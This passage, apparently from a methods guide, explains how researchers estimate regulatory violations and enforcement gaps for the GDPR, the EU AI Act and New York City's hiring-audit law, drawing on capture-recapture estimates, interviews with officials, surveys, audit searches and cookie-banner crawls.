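| Obscure | 550 | 110 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 650 | 200 | 150 | 100 |

The bottom row has the same 200, 150 and 100 as before, but the true total is 650. The formula gives less than half of that because the overlap consists almost entirely of famous cases that anyone would have recorded. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one collector concentrated on Spain and the other on Germany, because the overlap would then be small.

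The US Bureau of Justice Statistics faced this problem when it estimated killings by police over eight years. One of its lists had 3,620 deaths and the other 3,385, with 1,681 on both. The simple formula gives about 7,290 deaths, and the Bureau's more detailed version gave 7,427. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, objected that the lists were unlikely to be independent. More than half the states had relied on the media alone to identify deaths for one list, and killings that attract media attention are also more likely to appear on the other.

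With three or more lists, a researcher can estimate how far each pair overlaps beyond chance. Lum and Ball had several lists of killings from each of Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, and most pairs overlapped more than independence would predict. They corrected the American figures for police homicides by the same amounts and estimated a total of about 10,000 deaths, which implies that the two official lists had missed nearly half. The correction assumes that American record-keeping resembles that of the five countries, and the estimate is imprecise. Their paper *How many police homicides in the US?* gives a range of 7,931 to 13,965 from the Colombian data alone.

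The two best-known databases of AI incidents would give a similarly low estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and notes that the two probably use many of the same sources and share the limits of news reporting. The databases also define an incident differently and sometimes group related events into one entry, so matching their entries would be hard. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would help because an authority's case file can record a harm that never made the news.

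A GDPR fine that an authority never discloses cannot appear in any private database, so even with perfectly independent databases, researchers can estimate only the number of disclosed fines. Only official totals, such as the EDPB's table, can include undisclosed ones.

Ormosi applied recapture to cartels by following firms that the European Commission caught more than once between 1985 and 2005, instead of comparing lists. From these repeat catches, Ormosi estimated that the Commission discovers less than a fifth of cartels. Firms that have never been caught are probably better at hiding, so the true share may be lower still. The method is attractive for AI because it suits secret conduct. But a fine may make a company more careful or put it under closer watch, and either would change its chance of being caught again. The method also needs many repeat offenders, and AI enforcement has few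 so far.

### Claims that need no estimate

Researchers often have no random inspections, internal files or independent lists to work from. Published decisions still give them a minimum number of violators. If an authority has sanctioned 20 companies over AI and no court has overturned those decisions, at least 20 companies broke the rules. The decisions also show what the authority regards as a breach, which matters to any other company doing the same thing.

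Comparisons between countries are riskier, but a researcher can calculate how much two authorities would have to differ for a conclusion to fail. Suppose one country has published 60 AI decisions and another, with a similar economy, has published 20. The two could have equal numbers of breaches if a breach in the second country were a third as likely to lead to a published decision. Publication policy alone could easily explain that, since authorities A and B differed fivefold in the share of sanctions they published. If the counts were 600 and 5, differences between the authorities would be a much less likely explanation. Even if one authority published five times the share of its sanctions and detected four times the share of breaches, those differences would account for a ratio of only 20 to 1, not 120 to 1.

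Changes in the number of cases at one authority are easier to interpret, as long as its staff, publication policy and sources of complaints have stayed much the same. Researchers should check this, because a new complaint form on the authority's website could double the number of cases in a year.

Researchers can infer least from a record with no cases. If inspectors had visited 100 randomly chosen companies and found no breach of the AI Act, the true breach rate would probably be below 3%. The Act's public record still appears to be empty, but nobody outside the authorities knows how many companies they have examined, so the empty record is compatible with any breach rate.

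## Interviews and surveys with regulators and the regulated

Researchers interview officials because much enforcement work leaves little written record. Outsiders cannot tell from an empty public record how many companies an authority has examined, but the official in charge of inspections could probably tell them in a minute. A case officer may tell a company over the phone to fix a form, or leave a complaint unopened because a colleague has resigned. A manager may settle for a reprimand because a fine would mean years in court. If the authority publishes a decision at all, it is unlikely to mention such details.

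Companies, and the lawyers and auditors they hire, can describe their side of dealings with regulators. Researchers can also survey many people with the same questions to estimate how common an opinion is, which they cannot do with a few dozen interviews. In a survey, though, they cannot ask respondents what they meant.

For *GDPR in practice* (June 2024), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed staff of data protection authorities in every EU country. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who carry out or prepare the bias audits that New York City's hiring law requires for *Auditing Work* (June 2024).

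### Choosing people and gaining entry

Researchers interview officials in different roles because the head of an authority knows the budget and the politics, while a case officer knows which complaints have sat unopened for a year. They also need to include authorities of different sizes and ages. FRA found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries generally had the worst shortages of money and staff, so a study of a few large, long-established ones would have underestimated these shortages.

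Companies are harder to sample because no list shows which ones use AI, so many researchers rely on snowball sampling, in which each interviewee recommends others. This works well in a small trade where people know each other, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Researchers can reduce this bias by starting with several people who have never met.

Officials usually need a superior's permission to talk. FRA had an unusual advantage because the European Commission had asked for the study. A doctoral student who writes to the same authority may only reach the press office. If the head of the authority picks the interviewees, the researcher should report that, because few managers would choose an outspoken critic of the office. The researcher should also report how many people refused.

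### Writing the questions

Most studies of enforcers use semi-structured interviews. The interviewer asks everyone the same ten or fifteen questions but follows up freely, so answers are comparable and officials can raise points the researcher had not thought of.

The wording of an interview question largely determines whether an official describes events or recites policy. The examples below are for an official at a market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act.

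| Topic | Weak question | What goes wrong | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped cases | Do you ever drop AI cases for lack of staff? | It suggests the answer and invites a bare yes or no | Tell me about the last AI complaint you closed without a decision. What happened after it arrived? |
| Priorities | How do you set your priorities? | The official can repeat the published strategy | Which complaints from last month have you not opened yet, and why those? |
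| Staffing | Do you have enough staff? | Almost everyone says no | Who here could examine a hiring tool's test data tomorrow, and what would they have to put aside? |
| Fear of litigation | Are you afraid of being sued by big companies? | Few officials will admit it | Think of the last case where you considered a fine and chose something else. Who discussed it, and what did they say? |
| Informal advice | Do you give companies clear and timely advice? | It asks two things at once, and only one answer is respectable | When did a company last ring you about its AI system? What did you tell it, and did anyone write that down? |

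Nearly all the better interview questions are about the interviewee's most recent case. People recall one case more accurately than they summarise their habits, and it is harder to make a real case sound neater than it was. One official's last case may be unusual, but the last cases of thirty officials make a rough sample of what the authorities do. It also helps to leave sensitive questions until late in the interview and to test the whole interview guide on a former official first.

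### Confidentiality, coding and when to stop

Officials who criticise their own authority take a risk, so researchers usually promise them anonymity. Groves and colleagues had every interviewee sign a consent form, removed names during transcription and kept the transcripts in password-protected storage. One interviewee still refused to let them use any quotations. Removing names may not be enough in a small field, because "the head of a data protection authority on a Mediterranean island" could be only one of two people. To avoid this problem, FRA also left out the country, except where it praised a national practice.

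Researchers code interviews much as they code written decisions, except that they often build the categories from the transcripts. One official told FRA that a lack of resources led to enormous backlogs, and a coder might label that answer "staffing" and "backlog". For the New York study, four researchers first produced 102 such labels. They compared notes and merged the labels into 16 broader codes, though their published list has only 14. Two people then coded every interview again, but the researchers don't report how often the two agreed.

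Researchers often stop when new interviews produce no new codes, as Jing and colleagues did after 18 interviews with Chinese engineers. This rule can end a study too early. Suppose that a tenth of officials have dropped a case for fear of a lawsuit and would say so if asked. The chance that *n* randomly chosen officials include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 85% for 18 interviews. But the chance that three interviews in a row miss the subject is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, so a researcher who stops after three unproductive interviews could easily never hear of it. FRA avoided the problem by planning three interviews at each authority in advance.

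### What data protection officials told FRA

The Commission wanted the study for its 2024 evaluation of the GDPR. Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA held 70 interviews across all 27 member states. At most authorities, interviewers spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for cooperation with other authorities, and an official who handled complaints, investigations or sanctions. FRA says that only five authorities provided fewer than three people. That cannot be quite right, because the other 22 would already account for 66 interviews, leaving four for the remaining five authorities. The error is probably only one or two interviews.

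The questions covered nine areas, including staffing, independence, new technology, investigatory powers, sanctions and cooperation between authorities. FRA drew up the questions in consultation with the Commission to avoid collecting the same information twice.

Interviewees talked mostly about complaints. The GDPR requires authorities to deal with every complaint, however minor, and an overwhelming majority of interviewees said that their workload had grown a great deal since 2018 while staff and money remained inadequate. Many authorities therefore put complaints first and did less to inform the public, advise on draft laws and open investigations on their own initiative. Respondents at two authorities said they could not meet their legal duty to address every complaint. Counts of published decisions do not show this trade-off, which biases them further towards breaches that people notice.

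Interviewees in only six countries thought their authority had enough staff. In almost ten, they said it had too few technical experts, and at least eight authorities trained specialists who then left for better-paid private-sector jobs. In two countries, high travel costs confined investigations to the capital. A researcher using a database of fines would find fewer cases outside the capital in those countries and might well conclude that provincial companies were more careful.

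Some interviewees said that companies and complainants increasingly took authorities to court over their decisions and delays, and that defending these cases was expensive. Others described difficulty getting information, because in many countries a company under investigation has no duty to cooperate. Some public bodies feared or distrusted the authority, so they had started new data projects without consulting it.

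Several of FRA's interviewees said that authorities were mostly unprepared to understand and supervise AI systems. Several also did not know what role they would have under the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. The interviews therefore reflect the views of data protection authorities before the Act became law. The sample did not include some bodies that countries have since chosen for AI Act work, such as Italy's cybersecurity agency.

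FRA says it did not check its interviewees' statements. It also reports most findings as the view of "some", "several" or "most" respondents, so "several interviewees" could mean officials in seven countries or three people in one office. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) lists the FRA study among its sources, so the official evaluation of the law drew partly on unchecked testimony.

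### Are the authorities really short of money?

Officials had a reason to stress shortages to an EU agency whose report would go to the Commission. The EDPB's figures for 2023 add little support for the officials' accounts because they also come from the authorities themselves. In those figures, 23 authorities called themselves understaffed and 20 said their funding was insufficient.

Evidence of understaffing is more convincing when it comes from a body that may have to pay for more staff, because that body has little reason to exaggerate the need. According to FRA, Lithuania's justice ministry audited staffing in 2021 and concluded that the authority would need twice as many people to do its job.

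noyb, which blames a lack of will instead, points out that authorities' budgets rose by up to 130% between 2020 and 2024, and that the Dutch authority received 62% more without imposing significantly more fines. This is a fair challenge, but fines are only part of what the money buys. Almost every authority also has duties outside the GDPR, such as freedom of information or consumer protection, according to IAPP's *DPAs on the ground*, a report by an association of privacy professionals. IAPP adds that the authorities described these duties in varying detail, which makes it hard to work out how much of each budget goes to the GDPR.

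At two authorities, legal officers told FRA that they could not open certain investigations because they lacked resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. The managers may have been defending the office, or the officers may have wanted more colleagues. The managers may also have had enough staff but assigned them to other work, in which case leaving those investigations unopened was a choice. Records of how staff spent their time could help to show which explanation is right. FRA would not have learned of the disagreement if it had interviewed only the heads, or all three officials together.

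### What auditors said about New York's hiring law

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people by video between July 2023 and January 2024. They found auditors through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from interviewees. Most of the 17 carried out audits, certified them or prepared companies for them. The rest included an independent consultant and a data scientist at an employment platform.

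The interviews revealed problems that readers of a published audit could not see. Employers usually rent their hiring software, so the auditor needs data from a vendor that has no duties under the law. One auditor described having to be aggressive with vendors to get it, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. New York's rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, but interviewees said that the practice continued, often based on names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half the applicants were men, which would not show in the resulting impact ratio.

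The same auditor who complained about vendors also said that the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Auditors also disagreed about their role. Some gave advice on reducing bias alongside the audit, while others thought that an independent auditor must not give advice. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

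Interviewees mostly liked the intentions of New York's law but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out wrong. Many criticised the law for letting employers decide that their own tools are exempt. One said that clients' first question was whether an audit was worth the money. In nine of the interviews, auditors brought up the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no such threshold, but the auditors felt obliged to address the rule because clients worried about it.

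An employer with a ratio of 0.6 therefore has a motive to keep its audit private. Groves and colleagues note that an employer may have an audit done and not publish it, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the possible reasons for a missing report. Neither team estimates how often it happens. Auditors could help them do so without naming clients, by reporting how many audits they had finished and how many they had later seen online. Some of the difference would not be due to violations, because an employer that stops using a tool after a bad result has nothing to publish. Sampling would still be a problem, because published audits were one of the main ways of finding auditors, so an auditor whose clients all kept their reports private was less likely to be invited.

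None of the New York study's 17 participants represented an ordinary employer or the city department that enforces the law, although state auditors later interviewed the department's staff. The participants came from the auditing side of the business, so the study's claims about employers are second-hand. Its conclusion that most companies considered their tools exempt may well be true, but accounts from 17 such people cannot establish it.

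Interviewing two people from one organisation can also count the same view twice. Groves and colleagues mark three pairs of interviewees who worked for the same organisation, so the 17 people represent 14 organisations. Two interviewees who rejected the title of auditor and thought that an auditor should not give advice appear to be one of these pairs, so they are probably describing their firm's policy rather than giving two independent opinions.

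The number of interviews behind *Auditing Work* is uncertain. An earlier preprint mentions 16 interviewees. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a companion report for policymakers, gives 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another. The difference hardly affects the findings, but outsiders cannot see the transcripts, so such details are among the few things they can check.

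### noyb's surveys of data protection professionals

In January 2024, noyb published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals working in European companies. Many people in this field are data protection officers, whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint to oversee compliance. Of the respondents, 74% said an authority that walked into an average company would find "relevant violations", and 70% thought authorities needed to issue clear decisions and enforce the law to ensure compliance.

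The survey also covered what makes managers comply. Of the respondents, 67.4% pointed to a fine on the manager's own company, and 61.5% said a fine on another organisation would have an effect. If they are right, fines have much less effect when authorities don't publish them. But people whose job is to warn managers about fines may overrate the effect of the warning.

The 74% figure is hard to interpret because respondents were judging other people's companies, which they may know little about, and because a "relevant violation" could be as minor as a badly worded cookie banner or as serious as secretly scoring customers. Asking about an average company does have an advantage, since few people would admit that their own employer breaks the law.

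Survey researchers can ask about rule-breaking with a technique called randomised response. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of companies are in breach. The added privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

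A larger problem is that noyb recruits respondents through its own channels. For a follow-up survey in July 2025, it used its social media accounts and GDPRtoday, a weekly newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers, according to noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026). Compliance staff have practical reasons to read such a newsletter, so the respondents were not necessarily activists. But people who follow a group that sues companies over privacy probably view those companies more critically than colleagues who don't follow it.

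If the 74% came from a random sample of 1,000 professionals, it would be within about three points of the true share, but that margin does not apply to volunteers. If professionals who think violations are widespread were twice as likely to respond as those who disagree, the true share would be 59%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 49%. Collecting ten thousand more responses through the same channels would not correct this bias.

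noyb's follow-up survey shows how far a sample of this kind can differ from the profession. noyb received 1,190 responses and kept 510, after removing people who had answered less than 75% of the questions or whose companies were not subject to the GDPR. Ireland, Denmark and Germany were overrepresented, and Italy, Spain and Poland underrepresented. Most respondents worked in organisations with at least 500 employees. Researchers can weight the answers to correct for country and organisation size, but they cannot correct for attitudes that nobody has measured across the profession.

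noyb says that it found no inconsistencies in the answers, yet on average respondents claimed to spend far more hours a week on GDPR tasks than anyone could realistically work. It argues that comparisons between tasks still hold. They do if people exaggerated every task by about the same proportion, which is doubtful, because tedious paperwork tends to feel longer than it is.

Respondents reported exceptionally little work on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, including those made by AI. From this, noyb infers that most companies make no such decisions. Companies may also be making automated decisions without recognising them, especially since the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores widened the definition.

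The GDPR requires organisations to give the authority their data protection officer's contact details, so authorities could get a much better sample by drawing names at random from the lists they already hold. With reminders and a published response rate, even 300 answers from such a sample would be more representative of the profession than 1,000 from volunteers. The lists would miss organisations that have no data protection officer, including many small firms.

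### Testing what people say

Officials defend their agencies and companies defend themselves, so researchers give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. The auditor who explained how easily one could pick favourable data was damaging the reputation of the trade. In noyb's follow-up, 82% of professionals working for organisations that decide how to use personal data said that current risk assessments reach a predetermined result. Many of them presumably help to produce those assessments, which makes the admission more credible but does not improve the sample. By contrast, auditors who say that the law should cover more tools would gain customers if it did.

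Other statements can be compared with documents. When interviewees praised their own authority's methods, FRA went back to them to verify the details and added an official source where it could. Danish officials said a reorganisation had cut case handling times from 2–4 years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. The Danish authority publishes its processing times, which could confirm the drop but not that the reorganisation caused it.

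Documents cannot correct for bias in who agrees to be interviewed. A company that settled its problem with one friendly phone call will describe a helpful regulator, while one that has just paid a fine will describe an arbitrary one, and either may accept an interview because of that experience. If the authority allows it, a researcher can draw companies at random from its list of closed cases, including those that ended without a sanction, and report which kinds of company refused. Former staff of the authority are also worth interviewing because they have less reason to protect it, though some will have left angry. FRA reports that many staff leave within a few years.

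Anonymous quotations are the hardest to check. One official told FRA that complaints had risen by 80% in two years and would probably exceed 20,000 that year. Readers could compare this with the authority's annual report if FRA had named the country. Few European authorities receive that many complaints, so the figure alone narrows down who was speaking. Researchers can make quotations easier to check while protecting speakers by letting a colleague outside the team read the transcripts under the same promise of secrecy, or by depositing them in an archive that controls access. They can also number the authorities, so that readers at least know whether five quotations came from five authorities or one.

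## Checking from outside whether organisations comply

Interviews and databases of decisions don't directly show whether organisations obey a law, because interviews depend on what people are willing to say and databases depend on what enforcers do. New York City's hiring law had been in force for almost two years when Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues published *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and they knew of no enforcement action under the law. Employers might have been following it, or the city might not have been checking. To find out which, researchers have to look at what employers do.

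Outside researchers cannot demand documents or inspect offices, so they have developed ways to examine many organisations using only what a job applicant, a customer or a website visitor can see.

| Design | What the researcher does | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people acting as users | Sends people to search or shop by a script and record what they find | Anything an organisation shows only to real applicants or customers |
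| Website crawl | Runs software that opens thousands of pages and records banners, cookies and files | Sites that block the software or behave differently in another country |
| Access requests in bulk | Uses a legal right to ask many organisations for the data they hold on the sender | Data that an organisation leaves out of its answer |
| Analysis of published documents | Collects the reports that a law makes organisations publish, and scores them | Organisations that publish nothing |

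### The search for New York's bias audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched in autumn 2023 for the bias audits and candidate notices that Local Law 144 requires. The city had been enforcing the law for less than four months.

The list of employers came mainly from Cornell's careers office. The researchers took 568 employers that had hired graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022, counting those that had hired a communication or information science graduate or at least two graduates of any subject. They added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from a pilot study, and removed businesses that were far from New York or had no presence in the United States. They drew 391 at random from the remaining 511.

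Employers of Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, so the study gives little evidence about hiring in warehouses or restaurants. Including employers from the pilot may also have raised the share found to have published audits. The pilot had looked for such audits and found them at 14 employers. If all 14 were among the 511, the random draw would have put about 11 of them in the sample, more than half of the 18 employers with audits that the study counted. Unless most of the 14 were also on the careers office's list, the rate among ordinary employers of Cornell graduates would be lower than the study's 5%.

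The students took part for extra credit and had an hour of training. They searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and the job site Indeed for at most 30 minutes, about as long as a determined job seeker might spend. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Each student checked four employers, for a total of 620 searches, or about 1.6 per employer. The researchers told the students to record anything that might be relevant, then checked what they had recorded. Only 31% of the documents that students identified as audit reports were audit reports.

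| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Some put them in a page footer, some in a list of frequently asked questions and some behind a drop-down menu. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success.

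The campaign and testing organisation Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. It sent 387 emails in the second round, and 26 employers completed the survey. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two of the other three supplied an audit report that the students had not found. If the employers that never replied had missed audits at the same rate as these 26, the students would have overlooked about 28 more. That estimate is surely too high, because an employer with a published audit has a good reason to answer, but the survey shows that a half-hour search can miss audits.

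### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer is complying. They did not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

They list seven possible reasons why a searcher finds nothing. The reasons differ in whether the employer has broken the law.

| Why the searcher finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
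|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private because publication looks risky | Yes, if it still uses the tool |
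| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how an employer uses it, so two employers can have identical software and only one of them needs an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study for a general audience, gives the example of a company that uses software to analyse candidates' voices and body language. If the company counts the result equally with a couple of other factors, the law does not apply. If the hiring manager in practice pays most attention to the software, the law does apply, but an outsider has no way of learning how much attention the manager pays to it.

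### The missing denominator

A compliance rate is the number of employers that did what the law requires divided by the number the law covers. The study gives a rough count of the employers that complied but does not provide the number covered.

Let *s* be the share of employers that the law covers, *c* the share of covered employers that publish an audit, and *v* the share of all other employers that publish one anyway. Then

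share of employers with a published audit = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *v*

Among the 267 employers with New York jobs, the left-hand side is 14/267, or 5.2%. If employers publish audits only when they have to, *v* is zero and the compliance rate is 5.2% divided by *s*. The middle column of the next table shows the result for three values of *s*.

| Share of the 267 that the law covers | Compliance rate if all 14 audits came from covered employers | Compliance rate if 5 of the 14 did not |
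|---|---|---|
| 5.2% (14 employers) | 100% | 64% |
| 10% (about 27) | 52% | 34% |
| 50% (about 134) | 10% | 7% |

The 14 audits are equally consistent with full compliance and almost none. A sample ten times as large would not help, because the uncertainty comes from *s*.

The assumption behind the middle column is also false. One employer in the study published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool. Others may do the same to avoid a dispute about the law's scope or to improve their reputation, and auditors have an incentive to sell them audits. Nobody knows how many of the 14 fell outside the law's scope. The rates in the right-hand column are based on five, which cuts each compliance rate by about a third. Allowing for such audits also means that the law might cover fewer than 5.2% of the employers, which the simple division rules out.

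The emails offer a crude estimate of *s*. Three of the 26 employers that answered, or 12%, said the law applied to them in some way, which would put compliance at about 45%. But only 7% of the emails produced a completed survey, and the employers decided for themselves whether the law applied. Industry figures are no better. Gerchick and colleagues cite a report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, use software to manage applications, and they found audits for only about 2% of those companies. But much of that software may only store CVs, so 98% cannot be taken as the share that the law covers. A better estimate would require asking each employer how it uses its tools and checking the answer, and the city's own review covered just 32 companies.

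Wright and colleagues propose two changes to the law. It would cover every tool that ranks or scores applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score, so an outsider who knew that an employer used such a tool would know that an audit was required. Employers would also have to send their audits to a public register, where outsiders could find them.

### What the published audits contain

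Researchers can learn more from the audits that do exist. Gerchick and colleagues collected every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Employers had posted some of the reports, and software vendors had posted others.

The six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. They looked through careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, tried keywords in search engines and compared their list with other researchers'. When they found an audit on an auditor's website, they often found several more by the same firm there. This method more easily finds the clients of auditors who advertise their work. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination by hiring software, but the team published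 its data and code, so others can check the results.

Employers and auditors often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The team began saving permanent copies, but had to leave out one report that vanished before anyone had stored it properly. It found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Audits are due every year, so the other 12 cases may be breaches, but it is equally possible that the employer stopped using the tool or that the report came from a vendor, on whom the law places no duty.

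The content of the audit reports was often poor. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who had applied. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and one auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit of random scores will find little bias whatever the tool does. Some employers posted identical results, probably because they had pooled their data, and readers cannot tell how much of the data came from each employer.

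### The four-fifths rule and the missing applicants

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the numbers a lawyer would need to apply this rule.

Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's penalties could reach at most $547,500 a year, and that a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a low ratio may therefore prefer to keep its audit private, as some auditors' clients have done. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took its audit down before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York.

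Their results fit this suspicion. Of 386 impact ratios in 13 different reports, only nine were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of their audits. These figures are compatible because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. The 13 reports had about 30 ratios each, one for every sex, ethnic group and combination of the two. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, about half of all reports would contain at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in particular tools, so the real share would differ, but the larger study does not show that hiring tools became more biased in 2024. A single low ratio among 30 is also weak evidence against a tool, particularly if the group is small.

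Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. Many people do not state their sex or ethnicity, and New York's auditors leave them out of the ratios and report only their number. Such gaps affected 83% of the audits, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants gave no ethnicity, and all of them belonged to one group, that group's selection rate would lie between two limits:

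selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the applicants whose ethnicity is missing, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants gave no ethnicity. If all 20 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 45/120 to 65/120, and the ratio from 0.75 to 1.08, so an employer that appears to pass the four-fifths rule might fail it.

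The method shows that 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. This is a deliberately extreme case, and it cannot be true of every group at once, because the same missing applicants cannot all be Black and all be Asian. When the team assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same ethnic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. These figures show how many published passes depend on applicants whose demographics the auditor did not know, not how many tools fail the rule. Auditors could narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate for those applicants, which the law does not require.

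The rule that lets auditors leave out very small groups removed another 20% of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample, most of them for Indigenous groups.

### Crawling cookie banners

Cookies are easier to study than hiring tools because software can detect whether the law applies. Under EU law, a website needs a visitor's consent to place advertising or analytics cookies on their device. A crawler, a program that opens web pages as a browser would, can record which cookies a site places and look for a button that refuses them. Researchers can therefore calculate a rate of non-compliance, which Wright and colleagues could not do for hiring tools.

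The result depends on how the crawler handles the cookie banner and where it connects from. For *RegTrack* (2026), a crawler visited each site ten times without touching the banner and ten times accepting everything, because a site may load different trackers in each case. It operated the banner successfully on 91–95% of the sites that had one. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) used separate runs for accepting and rejecting cookies. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) describes visits to the same 2,579 sites through connections in Paris and New York, and some sites blocked visitors from one city or the other.

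Most crawls record websites at a single moment. In one, Nouwens and colleagues found that 15% of consent interfaces met minimal GDPR requirements. In another, Bouhoula and colleagues found at least one violation on 72.2% of websites. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) cites both and tracks compliance over time. The researchers took 11,364 websites with national domains, such as .fr or .pl, from 30 European countries, and used two web archives to replay each site as it had looked at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Software then checked each replay for a banner and classified its buttons.

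Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, 73 (2.9%) offered a way to reject cookies in 2018 and 760 (30.7%) did in 2024. The trend is much more reliable than the percentages themselves, because when the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, they found that the software had detected only 53% of the banners. The 30.7% also overstates full compliance. It includes sites where visitors have to go to a second screen to refuse, a practice for which the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google and Meta. It also counts any site that has a reject button, whether or not the button works.

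Dimova and colleagues then compared the use of reject buttons in 23 countries with each country's enforcement record. Countries whose authorities had more cookie cases tended to have more reject buttons (a correlation of 0.42), and the correlation with published guidance on cookie banners was stronger (0.62). They call the relationship clear, but they counted cases through a keyword search of GDPRhub, a wiki where volunteers summarise selected decisions. Slovakia has no cases in their table but a high share of reject buttons (43%). They suggest a spillover from other countries, but the Slovak authority also imposes hundreds of fines that private databases miss. Countries with more active authorities may also have citizens who care more about privacy, which would produce the same correlation.

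Events in France give better evidence because the timing can be checked. The CNIL published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow it. On 31 December 2021, it sanctioned Google and Meta. By March 2022, 16% more French websites had a reject button, and a further 22% had added one by September. The researchers saw no comparable rise after the recommendation or the deadline. This suggests that the fines caused the increase, whereas the comparison between countries points more towards guidance. The French rise is not proof, because reject buttons spread across Europe that year and noyb had been sending complaints to hundreds of websites. One of the lead researchers also works for the CNIL.

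Authorities need a different kind of tool, because a legal case requires evidence about one website. The EDPB offers free website auditing software that officials can use to visit a site, collect evidence of its cookies and produce a report. Companies can also use it to check their own sites.

### Asking organisations for one's own data

The GDPR gives everyone the right to ask an organisation for a copy of their data, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. A researcher can send the same request to 200 companies, count the full, partial and missing answers, and calculate a compliance rate, since every company that handles the researcher's data must reply. Researchers cannot calculate this rate from authorities' decisions. Sun and colleagues found 54 decisions about organisations that had ignored a deletion request, but nobody knows how many requests those organisations, or any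 others, had answered.

To use this method, the researcher first has to become a customer of each company, so that it holds some of the researcher's data. A company may ask for proof of identity, which can be a sensible precaution or a way to discourage requests. The researcher can easily count late answers, but can tell whether an answer is complete only by checking for information the company is known to hold, such as a past order. A company that receives five identical letters in a week may guess that it is being tested and answer more carefully than usual.

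For studying AI, access requests have an advantage over searches of websites. An organisation that receives a request under the GDPR must say whether it makes automated decisions about the person with legal or similarly serious effects, and explain the logic involved. A job applicant in Paris can therefore ask the employer, while an applicant in New York who finds no audit on an employer's website has to guess whether the employer uses a tool. However, a company that misclassifies its own software will give a wrong answer in good faith.

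Authorities have begun to examine the same duties jointly. The EDPB published a report on one such exercise, on the right of access, in January 2025 and started another on the right to deletion that March. Unlike researchers, authorities can question organisations about their internal procedures, but an organisation that receives a letter from its regulator knows it is being observed.

### Labels on AI-generated images

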